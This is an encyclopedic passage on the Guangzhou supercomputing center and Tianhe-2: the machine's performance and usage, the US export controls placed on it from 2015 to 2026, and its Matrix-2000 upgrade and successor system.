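# The National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, Tianhe-2 and US export controls

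## The Guangzhou center and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer

The National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou (NSCC-GZ) is a public computing center on the East Campus of Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangdong province in southern China. Scientists, companies and government offices use it for calculations too large for their own computers, such as simulating the airflow around an aircraft or screening millions of molecules for a possible drug. Its main machine is Tianhe-2 ("Milky Way-2"), developed by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha. Tianhe-2 came first in six consecutive rankings of the world's fastest supercomputers, from June 2013 to November 2015. Another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, overtook it in June 2016.

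Tianhe-2 did most of its arithmetic on chips from the American company Intel. According to the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, the US Department of Commerce moved in February 2015 to stop NSCC-GZ, NUDT and two other Chinese centers from receiving Intel technology, citing concerns about nuclear research. NUDT later put chips of its own design into an upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, which HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A will use proprietary accelerator, boast 94 petaflops peak* (2017) describes.

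### Founding, money and management

References disagree on whether the center dates from 2013 or 2014 because it was set up in stages. Guangzhou officials had wanted a supercomputer since 2007, according to the Guangzhou Daily report *全球最快超级计算机落户广州* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2013). In March 2012 NUDT, the province, the city and Sun Yat-sen University agreed to build the center under China's policy of joint military and civilian development. The agreement made Guangzhou the sixth Chinese city with a public supercomputing center. Two months later NUDT supplied a small pilot system, which more than 60 organizations, mostly in biomedicine and genetics, used in the first year.

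When Tianhe-2 first topped the world ranking in June 2013, it was still in NUDT's building in Changsha, and builders in Guangzhou had not finished the shell of the building that would house it. The partners planned to move the cabinets and start using them in October 2013. *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application* (Lu, 2015) dates the center to 2013. Trial operation began only in April 2014, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients*, and references that give 2014 probably count from that date.

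The money came from the Guangdong and Guangzhou governments and the national 863 program, a state fund for high technology named for its launch in March 1986. Press reports put the cost at 2.4 billion yuan (about $390 million) or 2.5 billion yuan.

The province, the city, the university and NUDT run the center jointly. NUDT designed Tianhe-2 and remains involved in its operation. Lu Yutong, the NUDT professor who wrote the 2015 overview, helped design the machine and later became the center's director. The university mainly contributes people. Sun Yat-sen University's *Tianhe-2 becomes the world's fastest supercomputer and will enter SYSU East Campus* (2013) lists a new school of supercomputing, which planned to take 30 postgraduates that autumn, and two research institutes, one for supercomputing and one for big data. The city government deals with customers as well as costs. In June 2014,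 users complained about the machine at a meeting with a deputy mayor.

The center was not a closed facility despite NUDT's military status, and most of the uses its staff have described are civilian. But in 2013 NUDT listed "government security applications" among Tianhe-2's purposes, alongside simulation and analysis.

### How fast Tianhe-2 was, and by what measure

Supercomputer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. One teraflop/s is a trillion (10^12) operations per second, one petaflop/s is a thousand trillion (10^15) and one exaflop/s is a million trillion (10^18). A machine's peak is the speed its chips would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle, which no real program achieves. Engineers therefore also quote a measured speed, usually from Linpack, a benchmark that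 times the machine while it solves a large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by Linpack speed twice a year, and owners enter their machines voluntarily.

Tianhe-2 consists of 16,000 nodes, each roughly equivalent to a powerful server. Each node has two Intel Xeon processors, which are ordinary central processors that run the operating system and can execute any program. It also has three accelerators, chips that do most of the arithmetic and are faster at it because they devote more of their circuitry to performing simple operations in parallel. Tianhe-2's accelerators were first-generation Intel Xeon Phi chips, code-named Knights Corner.

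The peak follows from the parts list. Each Xeon has 12 cores running at 2.2 billion cycles per second, and each core can complete eight operations per cycle, which makes 0.2112 teraflop/s. Each Xeon Phi has 57 slower cores that complete 16 operations per cycle, for 1.003 teraflop/s. One node therefore has a peak of

2 × 0.2112 + 3 × 1.003 = 3.431 teraflop/s,

and 16,000 nodes have a peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. The accelerators supply 88% of this. A buyer who could no longer get new Xeon Phis would lose the main route to a faster machine, even with a free supply of ordinary processors.

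Dongarra, who introduced the Linpack benchmark and helps compile the TOP500, visited NUDT in May 2013 and wrote the first detailed technical description of the system. Owano (2013), in *Tianhe-2 supercomputer at 31 petaflops is title contender*, quotes the early test results NUDT sent for that report. A run of just over five hours on 14,336 nodes reached 30.65 petaflop/s, or 62.3% of their theoretical peak. The official result, which came weeks later, was 33.86 petaflop/s according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). This was again about 62% of peak and nearly twice the 17.59 petaflop/s of Titan, the American machine that had held first place.

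Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts during the Linpack run, or about 24 megawatts with cooling. It had 1.4 petabytes of memory, or 88 gigabytes per node, and 12.4 petabytes of disk storage. It filled 170 cabinets, 125 for computing and the rest for storage, communications and services.

Apart from the Intel chips, much of Tianhe-2 was Chinese. NUDT designed TH Express-2, the interconnect that carries data between nodes, which has 13 switches of 576 ports each at its top level. It also wrote the operating system, a version of Linux called Kylin. Users reached the machine through a separate front-end system, which ran on 4,096 FT-1500 processors that NUDT designed. Each FT-1500 has a peak of 144 gigaflop/s, so their combined peak was about 0.6 petaflop/s, roughly 1% of the peak of the Intel nodes. By 2013 NUDT had shown that it could build a world-class interconnect and a working processor, but not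 yet a processor that could do most of the machine's computing.

### A second benchmark

The TOP500's compilers warn that a rank reflects only a computer's ability to solve linear equations and gives no information about other applications. Linpack reuses each number many times once it has reached the processor, so it rewards fast arithmetic. Many scientific programs use each number only once or twice after fetching it from memory, so their speed is limited by how fast data can be moved. Physics Today's *Chinese supercomputer retains top spot* noted in 2013 that this difference had led some specialists to call for a new test.

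That test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), also solves linear equations, but nearly all of their coefficients are zero, as in simulations of fluids or structures where each point interacts only with its neighbors. Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 petaflop/s on it, about 1% of its peak. The HPCG list that TOP500 published in 2017 allows a comparison, since it still showed the Xeon Phi machine, though already under the name Tianhe-2A.

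| Machine | Linpack (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer (Japan) | 10.51 | 0.603 | 5.7% |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.86 | 0.580 | 1.7% |
| Piz Daint (Switzerland) | 19.59 | 0.497 | 2.5% |
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 93.01 | 0.481 | 0.5% |
| Titan (United States) | 17.59 | 0.322 | 1.8% |

Tianhe-2's HPCG speed was only 1% of its Linpack speed, but this result is better than it sounds. It was still the second-fastest in the world on HPCG, and Titan, which also used accelerators, kept almost the same share of its Linpack speed. The K computer, which used no accelerators, was slightly faster than Tianhe-2 on HPCG, although it had less than a third of Tianhe-2's Linpack speed. Much of Tianhe-2's TOP500 lead therefore disappeared on programs that depend on moving data.

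Cao Jun, a potential customer, had made a similar point in June 2013, before the machine left Changsha. He was a team leader at the Daya Bay neutrino experiment near Guangzhou, which produced large volumes of detector data almost every day. Interviewed by Chen for *World's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, might get very little use*, Cao expected the data to overwhelm Tianhe-2 and thought traffic between its computing units could be slow. He said a slower machine at the Chinese Academy of Sciences could do the job more quickly and for less money.

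### Software, electricity and idle time

Users had to rewrite their programs to benefit from the accelerators. Intel argued that the Xeon Phi made this easier. The company wrote in *Milky Way-2 Wins #1 Supercomputer in the World According to Top500.Org* that the earlier Tianhe-1A had combined processors and accelerators with very different programming models, which made scientific software slower and harder to develop. Rewriting programs for the Xeon Phi still took considerable work. To write a program for the full node, a team at NUDT itself had to divide the job among nodes, then among the cores within each node, then between Xeons and Xeon Phis in a ratio fixed beforehand. The team also rewrote the Xeon Phi part with special instructions that process several numbers at once.

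Outside users had less expertise to draw on. At the June 2014 meeting with the deputy mayor, Chi Xuebin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called Tianhe-2 "a giant with a super body" that lacked the software to go with it, and said some users would need years or even a decade to write the code. Yuan Xuefeng, then the center's director, acknowledged shortcomings and promised to train programmers. *China's Supercomputing Strategy Called Out* (Trader, 2014) reported that Lu Yutong defended the machine on most counts but conceded that China was behind in software.

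The claims that Tianhe-2 ran at 34% of capacity and that its electricity cost 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day ($65,000 to $100,000) have been repeated ever since that summer. Both figures appear to come from the South China Morning Post article of late June 2014. Trader repeated them in July and credited that newspaper for the utilization rate. The original article gives no source for either number and does not explain whether "capacity" means hours, nodes or something else. It also attributes to Yuan the claim that Tianhe-2 does in one second what 1.3 billion personal computers would need 1,000 years to do, which is wrong by a factor of more than a trillion. This is probably a misreported version of a comparison the Guangzhou Daily had printed a year earlier, between one hour of Tianhe-2's work and the work of 1.3 billion people with pocket calculators.

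The electricity figure is plausible. A system that draws 24 megawatts around the clock uses 576,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so the quoted range implies a price of about 0.7 to 1.0 yuan per kilowatt-hour. But 24 megawatts is the draw under full load, and a machine at 34% of capacity should use less, so the higher figure is probably an upper limit and not what the center was paying that spring. The 34% figure covers 120 clients in roughly the first three months of trial operation, when a new machine would be expected to have spare capacity, so it is weak evidence about later years.

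Lu answered the complaint about energy by comparing Tianhe-2 with two American machines, Titan and Sequoia, and said their consumption was nearly equal. This is roughly true per calculation, since Tianhe-2 delivered 1.90 gigaflop/s per watt, against 2.14 for Titan and 2.18 for Sequoia. But Tianhe-2 drew more than twice as much power in total as either, and the electricity bill depends on total consumption. The South China Morning Post reported that users ultimately paid the bill.

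### Running the whole machine at once

A 2016 test shows more directly how Tianhe-2 performed near full size. In *Computing Permanents for Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2016) asked how large a quantum device would have to be to beat the fastest ordinary computer at boson sampling. The task is to reproduce the pattern in which identical particles of light leave a network of optical parts. The probability of each pattern depends on the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with every term added. The best known methods need about N² × 2^N steps for an N × N matrix, so adding one to N roughly doubles the work. The calculation also splits into independent pieces, so it is close to ideal for a large parallel machine.

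The program scaled as expected up to about half the machine. Using only the Xeons, the team computed a 46 × 46 permanent in 2,096 seconds on 4,096 nodes and in 1,055 seconds on 8,192. Using 13,000 nodes, almost 60% more, cut the time by only 2%, to 1,034 seconds. The team's model had predicted between 635 and 813 seconds. Wu and colleagues attributed the gap to a few slow nodes, since the job ends only when the last piece of the result arrives. An attempt on 14,000 nodes failed because one node broke down and stopped the whole job.

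Wu and colleagues add that errors became more frequent as the number of nodes grew, and that long programs became hard to complete at large scale. They cite an earlier paper on reliability for the general rule. They did not measure an error rate on Tianhe-2, and one failed run is not enough to estimate it. All very large machines have this problem, because a job that needs every node can fail if any one of them does. Their main result, about 94 minutes for a 50 × 50 permanent on all 16,000 nodes with accelerators, is an extrapolation from runs on 256 nodes or fewer.

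### What the center ran, and for how many users

Outsiders had trouble finding out what Tianhe-2 was doing, as even the staff of the TOP500 ranking remarked in *Chinas Top Supercomputer Dramatically Speeds Genomics Pipeline*. Lu's 2015 overview is the fullest inside account of how the machine was used. The most demanding application it describes is a simulation of combustion in a scramjet, an engine for flight at several times the speed of sound, with 26.9 billion grid cells on 998,400 cores. At 195 cores per node, that is 5,120 nodes, just under a third of the machine. The version rewritten for accelerators ran 9 to 14 times faster than the original, so reprogramming could be well worth the work. In another project, researchers tested 40 million molecules against the Ebola virus by computer in 20 hours. Lu also lists aircraft design, seismic exploration, fusion and cosmology, as well as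 e-government, video processing, education and "smart city" services.

That second class matters for the center's best-known claim of success, that its number of users grew from some 300 to over 300,000 in ten years. Lu made the claim in December 2023 at the launch of a successor system, Tianhe Xingyi, according to *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统* (Ma, 2023). Lu credited the center's service platforms for particular fields, which let people run common kinds of calculation without writing the software themselves. If so, the growth is a real answer to the 2014 criticism that clients had to program everything on their own.

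The user count does not refute the charge that capacity sat idle. A student who logs in once and a team that occupies 5,000 nodes for a week each count as one user, and 300,000 people with small jobs could leave most of a 16,000-node machine free. The count also runs to 2023, years after NUDT replaced the accelerators, so it mixes two generations of hardware. Node-hours, broken down by job size, would show how much of Tianhe-2 was in use and how often anyone needed a machine that large.

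## The 2015 Entity List decision and the controls that followed

Two US decisions cut off Tianhe-2's supply of Intel chips. In 2014 the government refused Intel a license to ship chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. That refusal had already stopped Tianhe-2's upgrade when, in February 2015, the Department of Commerce added NSCC-GZ, NUDT and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha and Tianjin to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom specified exports require a license.

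### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. It names companies, universities, government bodies and individuals. Exporters need a license to send a listed party the items specified in its entry, even if other customers in the same country could buy them without one. The list began as a warning about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The government later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

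Each Entity List entry specifies which items need a license and how officials will treat applications, so a listing is not automatically a ban. Officials may review applications case by case, judging each on its merits, or apply a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome to get a license.

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a party, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

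The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is far lower than proof, and the committee does not have to publish its facts. It also gives no advance notice. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that listed NSCC-GZ, explains that notice would give buyers a reason to speed up purchases or set up aliases. A listed party can ask to be removed. The same rule removed a German entry, SATCO GmbH, after an unrelated company of that name complained, but the Bureau declined to publish the detailed information behind the decision because such reviews draw partly on classified material.

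### The license refusal of 2014

In August 2014 the Commerce Department notified Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied, and the government denied the license. The public learned of this only in April 2015, from an Intel statement quoted in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. Inspur was not on the Entity List, as CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported.

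Intel's statement did not name the projects or give the date of the refusal. Lu Yutong, Tianhe-2's deputy chief designer, discussed the embargo in July 2015 in an interview for Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer*. Lu said the Chinese side learned of it when Intel stopped its support services around the end of September and the start of October 2014, more than four months before the listing.

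The August notice appears to have used the "is informed" process, which lets the Bureau tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular customer or use, without adding anyone to a public list. This is an inference, because Intel did not identify the legal basis, but it would explain why the restriction stayed out of the news for eight months.

The published rule took effect on February 18, 2015, but attracted little notice until the press reported it in April. An employee at NSCC-GZ then told CIO, "We are not very clear on this situation." The committee did not answer The Register's questions about its reasons.

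### What the February 2015 rule required

The rule added eleven parties to the list, four of them Chinese. The other seven were people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that the committee accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Exporters needed a license to supply any of the eleven with items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including ordinary American goods as well as advanced processors. The usual license exceptions did not apply.

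On paper, the committee nevertheless treated the four Chinese institutions more leniently than the other seven entities, setting case-by-case review for them instead of a presumption of denial. It gave no reason for the difference. Case-by-case review allowed the government to license harmless goods for a university and three computing centers, but a license for the Xeon Phis remained unlikely because the government had already refused one.

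The committee gave its reasons in two sentences. It wrote that NUDT had used American processors, coprocessors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, located at the three centers, and that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", a category in the regulations that includes research, design and testing as well as manufacture. The committee did not specify who held this belief, what calculations were involved or which of the three centers had run them. It described only NUDT's conduct, so the published case against NSCC-GZ amounts to having housed a machine believed to have a nuclear use.

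### The nuclear allegation and the denial

The Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) restated the charge more specifically, describing NUDT's supercomputers as "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities." The original charge probably referred to simulation too. China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, and a country that does not test has to study its weapons largely by computer. This makes the allegation plausible for any very fast Chinese computer, but it is not evidence that Tianhe-2 in particular was used this way.

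Lu rejected the allegation. She told Scientific Computing World that the focus was basic science and technology, that NSCC-GZ was an open center and that she did not think "we should have secret work." She cited as an example of openness a May 2014 agreement between Britain and China that gave the Hartree Centre, a large British computing laboratory, access to Tianhe-2. She conceded that her university's name could be a sensitive subject.

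Public evidence does not settle the matter. Most of the publicly described uses are civilian, and foreign researchers could apply to work on the machine. But open access does not rule out confidential jobs on other nodes or at other times, and Lu had an obvious interest in denying them. NUDT itself had named government security as one of the machine's purposes, and the scramjet simulation that Lu showcased involved a type of engine that can power hypersonic missiles. The simulation weakens a blanket denial of military relevance, but it has no bearing on nuclear weapons, and no published job record, document or witness ties Tianhe-2 to them.

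### What Intel could no longer supply

Tianhe-2 kept running on its installed chips after the restrictions, but NUDT lost the accelerators for the planned upgrade and Intel's help with the ones it already had. Lu said that the first-generation Xeon Phis had suffered from many stability problems, and that NUDT and Intel had been working on them together until Intel said it had to stop.

The upgrade was supposed to raise the machine's peak from 55 to 100 petaflop/s while adding only 2,000 nodes, for a total of 18,000. According to Lu, enough Xeons had already arrived and NUDT had upgraded the interconnect. The engineers were waiting for Knights Landing, the second generation of Xeon Phi, and would then only have needed to swap the cards.

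The arithmetic shows why the missing part mattered so much. At two Xeons per node, the larger machine needed 36,000 of them, only 4,000 more than Tianhe-2 already had. Together they would have supplied

18,000 × 2 × 0.2112 = 7,603 teraflop/s,

or about 7.6 petaflop/s. The accelerators had to provide the other 92.4, which works out to 5.1 teraflop/s per node. Three of the old Xeon Phis gave a node only 3.0.

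TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* described a different plan, in which Tianhe-2 would double in size using the same Intel parts, doubling its original peak to 110 petaflop/s. Lu's version is more credible because she helped design the machine and her node count is consistent with faster accelerators.

Lu expected the embargo to delay the 100-petaflop/s machine by about a year. NUDT had turned to its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and also had to write a compiler, driver and mathematical libraries for it.

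### More names on the list: 2019 and 2021

The 2015 listing covered four institutions, so other Chinese centers and computer makers could still buy American processors. The Register predicted that a shell company could easily buy Xeons on the open market and send them on to a listed institution. The listing also did little to restrict chips that foreign factories made for Chinese designers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2019 that NUDT had since 2015 obtained goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", at four addresses missing from its Entity List entry. *Guofang keji* means "national defense science and technology" and is part of the university's Chinese name, but an exporter who checked customers only against the listed English name could have missed the alias. The Bureau added the alias and the addresses to the entry. It also changed the entry from case-by-case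 review to a presumption of denial, although its explanation of the changes covers only the alias and the addresses.

The same 2019 rule added NUDT's domestic rivals to the list. The Bureau identified three organizations leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, one capable of at least one exaflop/s. They were NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belonged to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. The Bureau listed Sugon and the Wuxi institute together with three companies tied to Sugon by ownership, one of which designed x86 server processors, a type Intel also makes.

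In April 2021, another rule titled *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more entities. Four were the national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the other three were the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. The Wuxi center housed Sunway TaihuLight, which had displaced Tianhe-2 in 2016, nearly five years before the center was listed.

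The Bureau accused the seven of supporting China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction. This is even less specific than the 2015 charge, because it leaves unclear which accusation applies to whom. All seven faced a presumption of denial, while NSCC-GZ, which had been on the list for six years, still had case-by-case review.

### From buyers to performance: the October 2022 rule

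In October 2022 the US government began to control computing power itself, regardless of the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave as reasons China's progress toward exascale machines, its ambition to lead the world in artificial intelligence, and its use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

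The rule, as published in the Federal Register, defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers), within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. That volume equals 400 of the Bureau's example racks, standing on 6,400 square feet of floor. The limit keeps computers scattered over a large site from counting as one machine. Because the definition uses theoretical peak, officials can apply it from a parts list, without a Linpack result.

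Tianhe-2 in its original form, at 54.9 petaflop/s, would have fallen below the line. The upgrade Lu described would have landed exactly on it.

An exporter needs a license if it knows that a chip or computer covered by the rule is for such a machine in China, whether or not the machine's owner is on the Entity List. The requirement applies to items for building, operating, maintaining or repairing the machine, and there are no license exceptions, even for replacement parts. Officials review most applications under a presumption of denial.

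Another part of the rule controls advanced chips and computers that contain them. A chip above the performance limits needs a license for any customer in China, even if the exporter knows of no link to a supercomputer. The Bureau expected this much broader control to produce 1,600 additional license applications a year, compared with five for the supercomputer control.

The rule also covers chips made outside the United States, through foreign direct product rules. Suppose a Chinese institute designs a processor and has a factory in a third country make it. Even if the processor contains no American parts and never passes through the United States, the Bureau treats it as subject to US rules if it is a direct product of certain American software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The factory then needs a license to deliver the processor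 if the buyer, the destination or the end use falls within the rule. The Bureau wrote that more conventional controls would not be effective because many supercomputer parts based on American technology were not produced in the United States.

This reach applies to 28 organizations already on the Entity List even when the item is not an advanced chip and is not going into a supercomputer. They include NSCC-GZ, NUDT, the six other national supercomputing centers listed by then, Sugon and Phytium. The Bureau marked their entries with a "footnote 4", and the wider license requirement took effect on October 21, 2022. The rule also moved NSCC-GZ from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, more than seven years after its original listing.

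### How far the 2015 case shaped the later rules

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited the Tianhe-2 decision as a precedent for its Entity List restrictions. It listed the Chinese organizations it had already identified as a concern, starting with those from the February 2015 listing, followed by those of 2019 and 2021. It also reprinted the 2015 sentences about Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 and extended the restrictions on all four institutions from the 2015 listing.

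The 2022 rule's 100-petaflop/s limit matches the peak planned for Tianhe-2's upgrade, but it is also a round number, and the Bureau did not connect the two. Michael Hayden, a former head of the US National Security Agency, recalled in 2015 that the United States had once restricted computer exports by "MTOPS", or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Register quoted him as saying he had argued for looser limits because the existing ones were hurting the American computer industry. The 2022 rule returned to this older method and applied it to one country.

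The two methods also have different weaknesses. With a list of names, officials can restrict a military university without restricting a hospital, but they must know who the buyer is, and buyers can use aliases or intermediaries. A threshold doesn't require that knowledge, but it also restricts civilian buyers, and chip designers can make chips that fall just below it. The government kept both methods. In January 2025, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the footnote 4 designation from the 2022 rule against organizations it accused of helping China develop advanced computing chips.

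### NSCC-GZ's entry and chip sales to China in 2026

As amended by the 2022 rule, NSCC-GZ's entry requires a license for all items subject to US export rules, including the foreign-made items described above, with a presumption of denial. Every department on the committee would have to agree to any change in the center's favor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated that voting rule in September 2025.

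US policy has loosened for other Chinese buyers. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

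The new policy still covers only chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. Exporters must also certify that the rules on prohibited buyers and uses do not bar the sale, so the relaxation does not exempt a listed party such as NSCC-GZ from the Entity List restrictions.

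Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information later reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

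Approvals have been far larger than known deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that records released by a House committee in November 2026 show licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped." The committee's report highlighted four Chinese companies, all on a separate Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). In July, Kessler had told Congress that H200 exports to China were "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

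By then, the chips needed a Chinese import license as well as an American license to enter China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries under its licenses, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

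## The hardware that replaced Intel's, and China's absence from the TOP500

NUDT replaced Tianhe-2's Xeon Phi accelerators with the Matrix-2000, a chip of its own design. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached the 100-petaflop/s peak originally planned, but years late. Chinese centers then built much faster computers and kept them off the TOP500 list. That changed in June 2026, when a machine called LineShine entered the list in first place.

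### How the Matrix-2000 works

The Matrix-2000 is a digital signal processor that NUDT adapted for scientific computing. Such chips are more common in radar and video equipment. Lu Yutong told a conference in July 2015 that NUDT had already worked with them for several years, according to the trade publication The Next Platform.

The chip has 128 cores in four groups of 32. Each core has two vector units, circuits that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A vector unit is 256 bits wide, so it holds four 64-bit numbers, and multiplying and adding in the same cycle counts as two operations per number. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 operations per core in each cycle. The clock runs at 1.2 GHz, so the peak is

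4 × 32 × 16 × 1.2 = 2,457.6 gigaflop/s,

or 2.4576 teraflop/s. This is nearly two and a half times the peak of the Xeon Phi it replaced. Dongarra, whose 2017 report on the upgrade HPCwire summarized, judged the new chip about equal to Knights Landing, the accelerator Intel could no longer deliver.

NUDT had hoped to put fast High Bandwidth Memory on the accelerator, but the finished chip used DDR4, the ordinary server memory of the time, according to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017). Dongarra counted eight memory channels, which at DDR4's rated speed deliver 153.6 gigabytes per second, or one 64-bit number for every 128 operations the chip can perform. (The Next Platform counted four channels, which would halve the bandwidth.) Tianhe-2 therefore remained weak at work that depends on moving data, even after the upgrade.

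Dongarra told HPCwire that NUDT claimed a factory in China had made the chip, and that NUDT did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. The chip's design is well documented, but the claim about where it was made comes only from NUDT. The difference between design and manufacture matters because US rules then did little to stop a foreign factory from making chips for a Chinese designer.

### From Tianhe-2 to Tianhe-2A

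Each node of the upgraded machine kept two Intel Xeons and received two Matrix-2000s in place of three Xeon Phis. Its peak was therefore

2 × 0.2112 + 2 × 2.4576 = 5.338 teraflop/s,

and the planned 17,792 nodes had a peak of 94.97 petaflop/s.

The Xeons supplied only 8% of this, but the machine could not run without them, even with Intel's accelerators replaced. Tianhe-2A needed 35,584 Xeons, 3,584 more than Tianhe-2, which fits Lu's statement that enough had arrived before the embargo.

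NUDT improved most of the other parts too. Memory grew from 1.4 to 3.4 petabytes, and the interconnect became 40% faster, according to *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017). Power use barely rose, from 17.8 to about 18 megawatts. The Next Platform concluded that efficiency rose from 1.9 to 5.3 gigaflop/s per watt, but this compares Tianhe-2's Linpack speed with Tianhe-2A's theoretical peak. Based on the theoretical peak of both machines, efficiency rose from 3.1 to 5.3, or about 70%.

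The new accelerator also needed new software, so NUDT wrote a small Linux-based operating system that runs on the Matrix-2000, a driver to connect it to the Xeons, and compilers for OpenMP and OpenCL, two standard ways of writing parallel programs. Users who had relied on OpenMP could probably keep much of their code. Those who had tuned programs with the Xeon Phi's own instructions, as one NUDT team had, would have had to redo that work because the Matrix-2000 has a different instruction set.

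The schedule slipped several times:

| Date | State of the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Knights Landing accelerators in time for the November 2015 TOP500 list |
| July 2015 | Matrix-2000 accelerators due in 2016 |
| September 2017 | About a quarter complete; full operation due in November 2017 |
| Probably June 2018 | First TOP500 result with Matrix-2000: 61.4 petaflop/s, with a peak of 100.7 |

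Asia Times (2023) gives the final score and peak but not the date they were first listed, which was most likely June 2018. If so, the upgrade came about two and a half years late, while Lu had expected a delay of about one year. Dongarra still thought it impressive that NUDT had matched Knights Landing and written the software in about two years.

The listed peak is 6% above the 2017 plan, so NUDT must have added nodes or raised clock speeds. The Linpack score was 61% of peak, almost the same share as Tianhe-2's. That score would not have returned the machine to first place, since Sunway TaihuLight had already reached 93 petaflop/s.

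The TOP500 list of November 2016 already calls the Guangzhou machine "Tianhe-2A", but that entry and those in the 2017 lists still show Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators and the old score. A reader who goes by the name alone could wrongly conclude that NUDT had replaced the accelerators by 2016.

### Tianhe Xingyi

NSCC-GZ unveiled Tianhe-2A's successor, Tianhe Xingyi, at a conference in Guangzhou on December 6, 2023. The center said the system used a domestic architecture, multicore processors, a high-speed network and large-scale storage, and would be used for scientific computing, training large AI models and data analysis. According to China Daily's *New-generation supercomputer unveiled* (2023), Lu said it outperformed Tianhe-2 in "CPU computing, network, storage and application service." The center did not publish the system's peak speed, Linpack score, node count or processor name.

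The only performance figure is an estimate by Chen Zhiguang, the center's deputy director, who said the machine had about five times the "general computing power" of Tianhe-2A, according to Asia Times. If Chen meant the whole machine, its peak would be about 500 petaflop/s, five times Tianhe-2A's listed peak. But "general computing power" may refer only to ordinary processors, as Lu's mention of CPU computing suggests. Tianhe-2A's Xeons had a combined peak of 7.5 petaflop/s, so five times that would be about 38 petaflop/s. The estimate is too vague to rank the machine, but on either reading it would be below one exaflop/s.

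The center upgraded Tianhe Xingyi in 2025, again without publishing technical details.

### Whether Tianhe Xingyi is Tianhe-3

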